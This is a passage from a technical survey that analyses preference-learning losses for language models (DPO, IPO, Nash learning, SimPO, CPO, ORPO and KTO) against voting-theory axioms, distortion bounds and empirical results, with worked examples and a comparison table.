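Ordinary IPO lacks this guarantee because its $\eta$ shrinks as voters join. Suppose one voter ranks A first, B second and C third, and the reference gives A and C equal probability and B almost none. At $\lambda = 1$, IPO gives A a probability of 0.66. If a second voter ranks A first, C second and B third, A's average lead over C falls from 2 points to 1.5, and A's probability falls to 0.62. Holliday and colleagues describe a variant, Borda-IPO, that keeps $\eta$ fixed by using differences in Borda scores as regression targets.

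DPO is monotone because an extra preference for $y$ over any rival never lowers $y$'s strength relative to any other response. A new voter's ballot, however, also ranks the rivals against one another.

### How a first-place vote can hurt a response under DPO

Holliday and colleagues prove the violation with an example that starts with three voters, who rank the responses A C B, C A B and C B A. The Bradley–Terry strengths of A, B and C are then in the ratio 3.14 : 1 : 9.88. When a fourth voter ranks them A B C, the ratio becomes 3 : 1 : 3. A's strength relative to B falls from 3.14 to 3, even though the new voter prefers A to B. This happens because the same ballot gives B its first win over C, previously the strongest response, which raises B's fitted strength.

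A's probability usually still rises, because C has lost so much strength. It falls only if the reference makes C so improbable that B is A's only significant competitor. At $\lambda = 0.1$, DPO raises the strengths to the tenth power, so the factor by which it multiplies the reference's odds of A over B falls from about 94,000 to 59,000. If the reference makes B 75,000 times as probable as A, and C is negligible, A's probability falls from 56% to 44%.

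A larger drop occurs with real rankings from CoVal, the OpenAI dataset. Holliday and colleagues took the reference probabilities of four responses from Mistral Nemo, an open model. One response had nearly all the probability, and another had a share of only $1.3 \times 10^{-14}$. Without one of the voters who ranked the improbable response first, DPO at $\lambda = 0.1$ gives that response a probability of 0.87. Including that voter lowers it to 0.27.

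The odds fell from 6.9 to 0.37, a factor of 19. If a single rival holds the remaining probability, the ratio of the two strengths changed by a factor of only 1.34, because $1.34^{10}$ is about 19. The preferences and the reference had opposite and almost equal effects, so a small change in the fit could decide the result. In another CoVal profile, adding a voter who ranked a response last raised that response's probability from 0.07 to 0.999.

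### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not give responses scores. It sets up a game between two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$. The first tries to maximise, and the second to minimise,

$$\sum_{y, y'} \pi(y)\, \pi'(y')\, p^*(y \succ y') \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

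The game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. That policy satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{M_y(\pi)}{2\lambda}\right), \qquad M_y(\pi) = \sum_{y'} \pi(y')\big[p^*(y \succ y') - p^*(y' \succ y)\big].$$

The quantity $M_y(\pi)$ is the average margin by which $y$ beats the policy's own responses. In DPO the multiplier depends only on the votes, but here it also depends on the policy, so the method can break monotonicity.

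For example, suppose nine voters rank A B C and one ranks B A C. The reference gives C 99.96% of the probability, B 0.037% and A 0.002%. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C are $(0.45, 0.10, 0.45)$. If the tenth voter now moves A to the top, they become about $(0.42, 0.06, 0.52)$, so gaining a vote lowers A's probability. This happens because B now does worse against A and becomes rarer. Since A beats B and C loses to B, A's advantage over C shrinks when B is rarer.

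Holliday and colleagues prove that this cannot happen for any profile once $\lambda$ is at least 3/8, and that it can happen at every smaller value. If every voter ranks all the responses, the threshold drops to 1/8. The higher threshold usually applies to preference datasets, because different people judge different pairs. A could then beat B, B beat C and C beat A, all unanimously, which cannot happen when everyone ranks all the responses. Munos and colleagues tried values from 0.005 to 0.02 in their experiments, far below either threshold.

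The involvement axioms fail at every $\lambda$, even with a uniform reference. In the proof for positive involvement, two voters rank the responses A C B D, and a third joins with the ranking A D B C. A's probability falls even though all three voters rank it first. The original voters agreed on the order of the other three responses, which concentrated the rest of the probability on C. Adding the new voter spreads probability more evenly among those three, and their combined probability rises.

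### Training in stages

DPO multiplies the reference policy by a factor that depends only on the votes, so two rounds of training multiply it by both factors, and the order of the rounds does not matter. Holliday and colleagues connect this with a form of Bayesian updating that the philosopher Hartry Field proposed in 1978, in which each piece of evidence multiplies a prior belief by a fixed factor.

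The analogy is limited because, by the formula, DPO's result depends on the number of batches, though not on their order. Suppose 20 people vote 14 to 6 for A over B. A single DPO run at $\lambda = 1$ multiplies the odds of A by $14/6 \approx 2.3$. If a developer splits the votes into two batches of 7 to 3 and uses the result of the first run as the reference for the second, the two runs together multiply the odds by $(7/3)^2 \approx 5.4$. Proportional Borda with a fixed $\eta$ multiplies them by $e^{8\eta}$ either way, because its scores add up. It also gives more weight to a larger number of votes, which DPO, as noted earlier, does not.

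Nash learning also depends on the order of training. If three voters' rankings form a cycle (A B C, B C A and C A B) and the reference policy is uniform, training on their votes leaves the policy uniform, since every response has an average margin of zero. Training next on a single voter who ranks A B C tilts the policy towards A. In the opposite order, the policy is no longer uniform when it is trained on the cyclic votes, so they change it and the final policy is different.

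Holliday and colleagues divided the voters in one CoVal profile into two groups and computed the result of Nash learning at $\lambda = 0.01$ in both orders. One response received practically all the probability in the first order, and a different response did in the second. This could affect a method that takes each training stage's result as its next reference, and developers often train models in several stages.

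### How often violations occur

CoVal contains 1,399 profiles, each with four responses ranked by an average of about 17 people. Holliday and colleagues combined the profiles with reference probabilities from Mistral Nemo and two Qwen models. They call a profile sensitive to a single voter if changing one person's ranking (for monotonicity) or removing one person (for involvement) would change the relevant response's probability by at least 0.01. The table counts violations of at least 0.01, and the ranges cover the three models.

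| Rule and axiom | Share of sensitive profiles | Share of all profiles |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, involvement, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 14–20% | 1.2–1.7% |
| Nash learning, involvement, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 4–10% | 0.4–1.1% |
| Nash learning, monotonicity, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 3–7% | 0.4–1.0% |

For DPO, "all profiles" means the 1,320 that meet the condition for a finite solution. Typical violations changed a probability by 0.05 to 0.1. Commutativity failed more often. Under Nash learning with $\lambda = 0.01$, the order mattered for some division of the voters in at least 18–21% of all profiles. Among those profiles, the median distance between the two final policies was at least 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

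How often violations occur depends on both $\lambda$ and the reference. DPO's involvement violations nearly disappeared at $\lambda = 0.005$ and were about as common at 0.5 as at 0.1. With a uniform reference, Holliday and colleagues found only negligible violations. Nash learning showed no monotonicity violations at $\lambda = 0.05$ or above, although 0.05 is well below the theoretical threshold.

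These calculations also predict what training does, at least for DPO. Holliday and colleagues trained a separate small adapter on each profile that noticeably changed the reference. The trained models reproduced 65 of the 67 involvement violations that the formula predicted. A practical algorithm for Nash learning matched its theory less well, sometimes favouring a different response that had started with a higher probability.

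Voting theorists, too, disagree about whether violations this rare matter. Some hold that only their frequency counts, while others hold that any violation casts doubt on the principle behind the rule, even in cases where the rule behaves well. Holliday and colleagues think the violations should make developers more modest about how well these methods represent people, but do not call either method misconceived.

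The frequency view seems stronger for DPO, with two qualifications. The overall violation rate is low largely because, in about nine profiles out of ten, no single first-place or last-place voter makes a noticeable difference. Where one voter does, violations are not rare. However, the largest reversals need a reference that makes one text many orders of magnitude more probable than another. The probabilities are also shares among four particular texts, which a model would hardly ever produce word for word. A drop from 0.87 to 0.27 is therefore weak evidence of how often users would notice a change.

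### Borda winners and majority winners

The axioms so far do not determine which response should win. Suppose three voters rank A B C and two rank B C A. The Borda scores are 6 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C, so B wins the Borda count. But A beats both B and C by 3 votes to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner.

With a uniform reference and $\lambda = 0.1$, DPO gives B about 95% of the probability. Nash learning with $\lambda = 0.01$ gives A more than 99.9%. Neither answer is obviously wrong, because a majority prefers A, but two of the five voters rank it last, while everyone ranks B first or second. The two methods can disagree like this only because these preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, under which the majority's choice would also have the highest strength.

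When preferences form a cycle, there may be no Condorcet winner. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside the group. If A, B and C beat one another in a cycle and all beat D, the Smith set is A, B and C. A method is Smith consistent if it gives only responses from this set. Smith consistency implies Condorcet consistency.

Shi and colleagues determined which games have these properties when there is no KL penalty. Let the payoff be a function $\Psi$ of the share $p$ who prefer the first player's response. The game is Condorcet consistent exactly when $\Psi(p) \ge \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for every majority and $\Psi(p) < \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for every minority. The exact values do not matter, so a learned preference model only has to get the majorities right. For Smith consistency, if $\Psi$ is continuous at one half, the payoff must also be symmetric:

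$$\Psi(p) + \Psi(1-p) = 2\Psi(\tfrac12).$$

Both $\Psi(p) = p$, which gives Nash learning, and the log-odds $\Psi(p) = \log(p/(1-p))$ qualify. In some preference models in use, the two shares for a pair may not add up to one, which can break the symmetry.

Smith consistency implies Condorcet consistency, so it also conflicts with preference matching. Giving up Smith consistency would not be enough to make matching possible, because the impossibility theorem described earlier applies to every smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences.

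When there is no Condorcet winner, a Smith-consistent game produces a mixture of responses, but its proportions need not reflect popularity. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. The equilibrium gives C two thirds of the probability and A and B one sixth each, although A has the highest average win rate.

### Distortion

Another criterion is how satisfied people are with the result. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assigns each person $i$ a utility $v_i(y)$ between 0 and 1 for every response $y$. Person $i$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\gamma[v_i(y) - v_i(y')])$, so choices follow utilities more reliably when $\gamma$ is larger. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility that any policy could achieve within the same KL distance of the reference to the average utility that the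 method achieves, so the ideal value is 1.

Comparisons lose information about how strongly people feel. Let $\gamma = 4.6$, so that a person picks the worst possible response over the best about 1% of the time. Suppose 19% of people get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response, while the other 81% get 0 from A and 0.1 from every other response. Each response then wins about half of its comparisons, even though the average utility is 0.19 for A and 0.08 for each of the others. If each person judges only one pair, no method can tell which response is A, however many people take part.

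Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss sets a lower limit on distortion, and that Nash learning attains it:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\gamma}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\gamma}}{1 - e^{-\gamma}}.$$

At $\gamma = 4.6$ this is about 2.34, so Nash learning achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility. The bound holds for any reference and any way of choosing the pairs. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this setting, do worse. Without a KL constraint, their distortion is higher than Nash learning's but at most its square, about 5.5 here.

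With a KL constraint, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially in $\gamma$. In the proof, nearly all comparisons involve a popular response C, which the reference policy almost never produces. Most people mildly like response A, and only a tiny minority likes response B. B beats C slightly more often than A does, so the fitted reward ranks B above A. The constraint keeps the trained policy away from C, so it mostly produces B, which almost nobody likes. If the developer chooses the two responses in a pair jointly rather than independently, the distortion can be unbounded even at a fixed $\gamma$.

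These failures depend on the compared responses having a very different distribution from the reference's. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two distributions match. Average utility is also only one standard, and a policy can score well on it while serving a minority badly. Still, the result complicates the case for the voting axioms, because at the values of $\lambda$ that developers use, Nash learning can violate monotonicity, involvement and commutativity yet has the best guarantee for average utility.

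### When responses share features

All of these results treat responses as separate items. In a network, a vote for A over B can also change the probability of C, because C may resemble one of them. Holliday and colleagues deliberately exclude this effect, so that any odd behaviour must come from the way a method combines votes. When they trained one adapter on 154 profiles together instead of one adapter per profile, the results moved noticeably further from the formula. Gölz and colleagues likewise consider one prompt at a time.

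*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) studies reward models, not DPO. Its voters are principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each response is a point in a shared feature space, and each principle prefers responses that lie further in its own direction. The axiom is Pareto optimality, which requires the reward model to score one response higher than another if every voter prefers it.

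Even this weak requirement can fail. In one of the paper's examples, a single voter scores a response as half its first feature plus its second. Response A is at $(1, 0)$, B at $(0, 0)$ and C at $(-0.01, 0.01)$, so the voter slightly prefers C to B. Suppose the reward is also a weighted sum of the two features, with weights of limited total size. Because A is far from both B and C, its comparisons with them affect the loss far more than the comparison of B with C. The best reward therefore puts nearly all its weight on the first feature, and it ranks B above C. With several voters, a large weight increases the loss on pairs they disagree about, so disagreement can limit the weights in a similar way without an explicit constraint.

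Pareto optimality can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. The polynomial result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and many other convex losses.

Changing the data helps more. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Pareto optimality holds, under further assumptions, when the comparisons are spread evenly across all directions of the feature space and the two responses are always the same distance apart. Even then, the reward model can contradict the majority's ranking. No real dataset is this regular, but the result suggests that developers could reduce violations of Pareto optimality by choosing or reweighting comparisons, without changing the loss.

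## SimPO, ORPO, KTO and CPO measured against the criteria

The impossibility theorems for interpolation and preservation apply to the quasi-convex family, whose losses measure only how far the policy has moved from the reference. SimPO, CPO and ORPO are outside this family because they have no reference policy, and KTO is outside it because it scores one response at a time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) presents SimPO, ORPO and KTO as special cases of a formula that also covers DPO and IPO. But that formula is a function of the log-ratio difference $h_\theta$, which none of these three losses uses, so theorems about the formula do not apply to them.

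Each loss therefore needs its own analysis. The papers that introduced SimPO, ORPO and KTO prove little about minimisers, and most of the results below are short derivations. Unless stated otherwise, the results assume exact population preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model and a separate parameter for every response. $\lambda$ is the multiplier inside the logistic function, as in DPO.

### SimPO

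Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, wanted the training score to match what a model favours when it generates text. The reference model plays no part in generation, but DPO's implicit reward depends on it. After DPO training, among the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly, almost half still had a loser with a higher average log-probability per token than the winner. SimPO uses this average as its reward:

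$$\ell_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\lambda}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma > 0$ is a target margin. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\lambda$ of 2 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5.

Averaging matters in SimPO because the loss has no reference model to cancel differences in length. Without averaging, training would have to overcome a large gap in total log-probability whenever the longer response was preferred. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, the model wrote long, repetitive text. The rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for that model, compared with 0.59 under DPO and 0.34 under SimPO.

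SimPO's reward still matches generation only loosely, because it uses the average log-probability per token, while a model samples a whole response according to its total probability. A 100-token response that averages −0.9 per token has a higher SimPO reward than a 10-token response that averages −1, but it is $e^{80}$ times less probable.

Inside the logistic function, DPO subtracts $\lambda$ times the reference's log-ratio, while SimPO subtracts a constant margin $\gamma$. Meng and colleagues compare this margin to the target in IPO. The resemblance is limited, because IPO's loss rises once the gap passes its target, while SimPO's keeps falling. SimPO, like DPO, therefore has no finite minimum when each pair has one label. Similarly, if a rare response is the only one that has never lost a comparison, it receives all the probability at every $\lambda$.

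With the whole population's votes and $\gamma = 0$, the minimiser satisfies

$$\frac{\log\pi(y \mid x)}{|y|} = \frac{\log\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\lambda} + c,$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If all responses have $n$ tokens, the policy is proportional to $(\pi^*)^{n/\lambda}$. For one-token responses at $\lambda = 1$ this is exactly $\pi^*$, whatever the starting model. For 100-token responses at $\lambda = 2$, a 2-to-1 preference turns into odds of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$ to 1. A positive margin exaggerates majorities further. If 70% of people prefer one response, the best gap between the two rewards is 0.85 without a margin and 1.43 with $\gamma = 1$.

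As $\lambda$ tends to zero, the most preferred response receives all the probability. As $\lambda$ grows, all responses approach the same average log-probability, so if they have equal lengths, the distribution approaches uniform rather than the reference. SimPO therefore satisfies neither interpolation criterion. It preserves a good reference only if $\gamma = 0$ and every response has $\lambda$ tokens.

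Nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the policy near its starting point, so the training has to do so. Meng and colleagues credit a small learning rate, varied preference data and the ability of large models to learn from new data without forgetting. They measured the KL divergence from the starting model on held-out winning responses and found it reasonably small. The divergence shrank as $\lambda$ rose, though less than under DPO. They acknowledge that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss with a degenerate model, and Hu and colleagues conclude that developers can never train SimPO to convergence. A larger target margin pushes the policy further from its starting point, although Raheja and Pochhi list the margin as SimPO's form of regularisation.

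SimPO does not reliably prevent likelihood displacement either. Its update moves the parameters along $g_w/|y_w| - g_l/|y_l|$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the winner's and loser's log-probabilities. Dividing by length gives the shorter response's gradient more relative weight than it has in DPO. Meng and colleagues found that a larger $\gamma$ lowered the winners' average log-likelihood.

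### CPO

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) also drops the reference, but it keeps total log-probabilities and adds a likelihood term on the winner. In the form that Meng and colleagues give, with $\alpha$ as the weight of that term,

$$\ell_{\text{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

At $\lambda = 1$, CPO differs from the compositional EXPO loss only in its second term.

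Let $m(y)$ be the share of a prompt's comparisons that $y$ wins. Averaged over the data, the likelihood term equals $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ plus a constant. The minimiser tends to a policy proportional to $(\pi^*)^{1/\lambda}$ as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, and to $m$, which is also the target of ordinary fine-tuning on winners, as $\alpha$ grows. In the three-response example, with all pairs equally common, $m$ is about $(0.51, 0.36, 0.13)$. At $\lambda = 1$, the CPO minimiser is close to $\pi^* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ when $\alpha$ is very small, reaches $(0.54, 0.34, 0.12)$ at $\alpha = 1$, and approaches $m$ as $\alpha$ grows further.

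CPO therefore reaches $\pi^*$ at one end, but it fails strong interpolation because the other end is $m$ instead of the reference. The difference may be small in practice, because developers often make the starting model by fine-tuning on the winners, which also moves it towards $m$.

The minimiser also stays close to $m$ at intermediate settings. Setting the derivative for one response to zero shows that $\alpha\pi(y)$ equals $\alpha m(y)$ plus the net push from the preference term. Each comparison that $y$ wins contributes a push of at most $\lambda$, so

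$$\pi(y) \le \Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\Big)\, m(y).$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, no response's probability can exceed its share of wins by more than 10%, so CPO with these settings is mostly fine-tuning on the winning responses.

This bound gives some protection where data are scarce. In the earlier example of a rare response that won both of its comparisons among 1,000 pairs, CPO with these settings would give that response a probability of at most 0.22%, compared with 96% under the KL penalty. More generally, if the pairs come from the reference and the whole population votes, $m(y)$ is at most $2\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so the minimiser gives no response more than 2.2 times its reference probability. But this does not prove that CPO nearly matches every well-covered policy, as a single-policy guarantee would require.

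With one pair and one label, both terms of the CPO loss reach zero when the winner has a probability of 1. The minimum is unique but degenerate, and it does not depend on $\lambda$, $\alpha$ or the starting model. On the three labels that Azar and colleagues used (A beat B, B beat C, A beat C), CPO at $\lambda = \alpha = 1$ gives A, B and C probabilities of $(0.75, 0.25, 0)$, while DPO gives A all the probability. B keeps some probability under CPO because it won once.

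CPO can meet the preservation criterion because its loss does not depend on the reference. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses and 70% of people prefer the first. At $\lambda = 1$, both terms of the loss are lowest when the policy gives the first response a probability of 0.70, so training ends there for any $\alpha$, whether the starting policy is good or bad. At $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the probability ends at 0.72. With three responses, the exact result no longer holds, since the policy moves towards $m$ even if it starts at $\pi^*$.

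CPO's likelihood term protects substantially against displacement. It makes the loss weight the winner's gradient at least $1 + \alpha/\lambda$ times as heavily as the loser's, a factor of 11 at the settings above. The winner can still lose probability if the two gradients are similar enough in direction and the loser's gradient is much larger.

### ORPO

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, started from a problem with ordinary fine-tuning. When they trained OPT-350M, a small open model, on winning responses alone, the log-probabilities of the losing responses rose as well. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a penalty for this to the fine-tuning loss. Write $P(y)$ for the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, so that $\log P(y)$ is the average that SimPO uses. With a weight $\omega$ on the penalty,

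$$\ell_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P(y_w) - \omega\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P(y_w)}{1-P(y_w)} - \log\frac{P(y_l)}{1-P(y_l)}\right).$$

*RainbowPO* (2024) describes ORPO as similar to CPO, but with length averaging added and odds in place of probabilities. Hong and colleagues chose odds for ORPO because an odds ratio can separate the two responses while suppressing the loser less. If $P$ is 0.6 for the winner and 0.4 for the loser, the log probability ratio is 0.41 and the log odds ratio is 0.81. When they used probability ratios instead, the losers' average log-probability quickly fell below −4.

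The limits are easiest to see with one-token responses. As $\omega$ tends to zero, only fine-tuning on winners is left, so the minimiser is $m$. As $\omega$ grows without limit, each response's odds become proportional to $\pi^*(y)$. The three-response example gives:

| Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\omega \to 0$ | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| $\omega \to \infty$ | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

Neither limit is the reference, the single best response or $\pi^*$, so ORPO fails both interpolation criteria. The two limits are also nearly the same, so $\omega$ does not work as a regularisation strength. For a prompt with two responses, one of which is preferred 70% of the time, the preferred response's probability is 0.70 at the lower limit, 0.68 at $\omega = 0.1$ and 0.60 at the upper limit, wherever training starts. ORPO therefore fails the preservation criterion, though only narrowly at small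 $\omega$.

For longer responses, however, averaging over tokens favours shorter text. In the limit of small $\omega$, a 50-token response is twice as probable as a 100-token response that wins equally often. At large $\omega$, small differences per token add up. If the less popular response has a $P$ of 0.4, a 70% majority for the other response requires its $P$ to be about 0.61. Over 100 tokens, this difference makes the popular response $e^{42}$ times as probable.

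If the data contain only one label on one pair, ORPO's loss is at its minimum when the winner has a probability of 1, for any positive $\omega$. CPO has the same degenerate minimum.

The gradient of the penalty contains a factor of $1/(1-P)$ for each response. Hong and colleagues say that this factor amplifies the gradient when $P$ is low, but it does the opposite: it is 1.1 at $P = 0.1$ and 10 at $P = 0.9$. If the two responses start with equal lengths and equal $P$, the winner's gradient has

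$$1 + \frac{2(1-P)}{\omega}$$

times the weight of the loser's. At $P = 0.5$ this ratio is 11 for $\omega = 0.1$, 3 for $\omega = 0.5$ and 2 for $\omega = 1$. Protection against displacement should therefore weaken as $\omega$ rises, and Hong and colleagues observed this when they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. The winners' log-probabilities rose at 0.1 and 0.5 but fell at 1.0, along with the losers'. The effect also depends on the model and the data, because with OPT-350M on Anthropic's data the winners held up even at 1.0.

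### KTO

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took their loss from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes. In that theory people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs no pairs, only single responses marked good or bad. With $r_\theta(y) = \log[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, the loss on one response is

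$$\ell_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} a_+\big[1 - \sigma(\lambda(r_\theta(y) - z_0))\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is good,} \\ a_-\big[1 - \sigma(\lambda(z_0 - r_\theta(y)))\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is bad.} \end{cases}$$

The weights $a_+$ and $a_-$ both default to 1. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Because sampling from the policy is slow, Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate $z_0$ by pairing each prompt in a small batch with another prompt's response and averaging the log-ratios, replacing a negative average with zero. When $z_0 = 0$ and the weights are equal, KTO on a preference pair is the same loss as APO-zero, apart from a constant.

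Training treats $z_0$ as a constant at each step even though it depends on the policy, so the updates do not follow the gradient of the stated loss. For example, suppose there are only two possible responses, one marked good and one bad, the reference model gives them equal probability, and $\lambda = 1$. The stated loss is lowest when the good response has a probability of about 99.5%, but the updates keep pushing it towards 100%. Hu and colleagues warn that treating $z_0$ as a constant could compromise convergence. It does little harm in this example, but neither paper proves that the updates converge in general.

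The policies at which the updates would stop are a better guide than the loss. Suppose a share $s(y)$ of a response's $n(y)$ labels are good. With equal weights, the average push on its log-probability is proportional to

$$n(y)\,\big(2s(y) - 1\big)\,\sigma'\big(\lambda(r_\theta(y) - z_0)\big),$$

which is positive if most of its labels are good and negative if most are bad. The updates can stop only where each response's push equals its probability times the sum of all the pushes. If every response has positive probability, all the pushes must then have the same sign. So when some responses are mostly good and others mostly bad, the updates never stop at such a policy, and in particular never at the reference, for any $\lambda$. KTO therefore fails preservation and both interpolation criteria.

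On a prompt with two responses, the more popular one ends up with all the probability, whether its majority is 51% or 90%. In the three-response example at $\lambda = 0.1$, the updates lead to about $(0.86, 0.14, 0)$. B keeps some probability because it wins 54% of its comparisons, while C loses all of its probability because it wins only 20%. Unequal weights change the share of good labels a response needs to keep any probability. At $a_+/a_- = 1.5$, the upper end of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for balanced data, it needs more than 40%.

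A large $\lambda$ still keeps a trained model near the reference, because it makes the push fade sooner. At $\lambda = 10$, a response whose log-ratio is 0.5 away from $z_0$ gets only about 3% of the maximum push, so the policy moves very slowly even though it has not reached a minimum.

The same fading limits the effect of wrong labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's gradient tends to zero as its log-ratio moves far above or below $z_0$, provided the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded. A good response marked bad by mistake therefore loses its influence once the policy strongly favours it. By contrast, when the implicit reward contradicts a label by 5, DPO gives the pair 99% of its maximum weight, while KTO gives an example that far from $z_0$ about 3%. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO also ignores correct examples that are hard to learn, and suggest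 a smaller $\lambda$ and more passes over the data.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" also proves that when labels contradict each other and the reference model favours the minority's choice strongly enough, the DPO optimum still gives that choice more probability, whereas a KTO update with equal weights raises the probability of the majority's choice relative to the minority's. This compares DPO's final policy with the direction of KTO's updates, and DPO also moves the policy towards the majority's choice. But DPO stops, while KTO continues until the minority's choice has no probability. KTO's behaviour is an advantage if the minority labels are mistakes and a disadvantage if they reflect real differences in taste.

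KTO partly protects against displacement. If a winner and loser from the same pair appear in one batch, their gradients start with equal weight, as in DPO, but the loser's weight fades as its probability falls. At $\lambda = 0.1$, with $z_0 = 0$ and the winner still at its reference probability, a loser whose log-probability has fallen by 50 has about one thirty-eighth of the winner's weight. However, the upward push on a winner also fades if its probability falls far. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that when the learning rate is too high, the implied rewards of good and bad responses both decline.

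### All ten losses compared

Ignoring χPO's clipping, $f$-DPO and χPO maximise expected reward minus $\lambda$ times a divergence. They satisfy weak interpolation because the reward decides the result at small $\lambda$ and the divergence decides it at large $\lambda$. SquaredPO's score, $\log(t)/t$, cannot exceed 0.37. The required differences between scores grow without limit as $\lambda$ tends to zero, so every response except the best must lose all its probability. As $\lambda$ grows, all the scores must become equal, which happens only at the reference.

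With one label, χPO's clipping makes the loss flat beyond a certain gap, so the loss has many finite minimisers. The displacement column gives the ratio of the weight on the winner's gradient to the weight on the loser's at the first step. We use this ratio because the displacement condition of Pipano and colleagues depends on how one writes the penalty. A higher ratio means more protection against displacement, but no finite ratio guarantees that the winner gains probability.

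Raheja and Pochhi restate Song and colleagues' coverage theorem as a result about offline contrastive methods in general, but the theorem is only about DPO and IPO. It therefore does not establish whether the same result holds for SimPO, ORPO, KTO or CPO.

In the table, P marks an entry that a published paper proves, and D marks one that follows from a short derivation. A question mark means that none of the works cited above settles the entry.

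| Loss | Interpolation | Finite minimum | Preservation | Displacement: winner's relative weight | Single-policy coverage guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions* | *Population votes on all pairs; Bradley–Terry model; no unanimous pairs; any policy possible* | *One pair, one label; separate parameters* | *As for interpolation; one $\lambda$ for all prompts* | *First step from the reference on one pair* | *Pairs come from the reference* |
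| DPO | Weak only (P) | No (P) | No (P) | 1 (D) | No (P) |
| IPO | Weak only, even with unanimous pairs (P) | Yes (P) | No (P) | 1 (D) | No; needs global coverage (P) |
| $f$-DPO | Not strong (P); weak (D) | No (P) | No (P) | 1 (D) | Depends on the divergence: no for DPO's, yes for χPO's (P) |
| χPO | Not strong (P); weak without clipping (D) | Yes, but not unique (D) | No (P) | 1 (D) | Yes, if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the network can express the penalised optimum (P) |
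| SquaredPO | Weak only (D) | No (D) | No (D) | 1 (D) | ? |
| EXPO | Strong (P) | Yes, if only two responses are possible (D) | Yes (P) | 1 for the preference term (D); effect of the compositional loss's KL term: ? | ? |
| SimPO | Neither (D) | No (D) | Only if $\gamma = 0$ and all lengths equal $\lambda$ (D) | Loser's length ÷ winner's length (D) | No, at the exact minimum (D) |
| ORPO | Neither (D) | No; winner gets probability 1 (D) | No (D) | $1 + 2(1-P)/\omega$ for equal lengths and equal $P$ (D) | ? |
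| KTO | Neither (D) | No; updates end at a degenerate policy (D) | No, with equal weights (D) | $a_+/a_-$, rising as the loser falls (D) | ? |
| CPO | Neither, but reaches $\pi^*$ at $\lambda = 1$ as $\alpha \to 0$ (D) | No; winner gets probability 1 (D) | Only in special cases, such as $\lambda = 1$ with two possible responses (D) | At least $1 + \alpha/\lambda$ (D) | ?; no response exceeds $2(1 + \lambda/\alpha)$ times its reference probability (D) |

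## Measured performance and sensitivity to tuning

If the formal criteria matter in practice, losses that meet more of them should train better models. This is hard to test, because the same $\lambda$ keeps models trained with some losses much closer to the reference model than models trained with others. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning each loss separately.

### Eight losses with equal tuning

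Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful comparison of this kind in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They compared eight losses, and every run had ordinary fine-tuning and then a separate preference stage. For nearly every loss, they searched over both $\lambda$ and the learning rate. They had to adapt ORPO and a relative called ASFT, which have no $\lambda$ of this kind and train in one stage by adding a likelihood term on the winner to a preference term. They removed the likelihood term, fine-tuned the model beforehand instead, and multiplied the log-odds in the preference term by $\lambda$.

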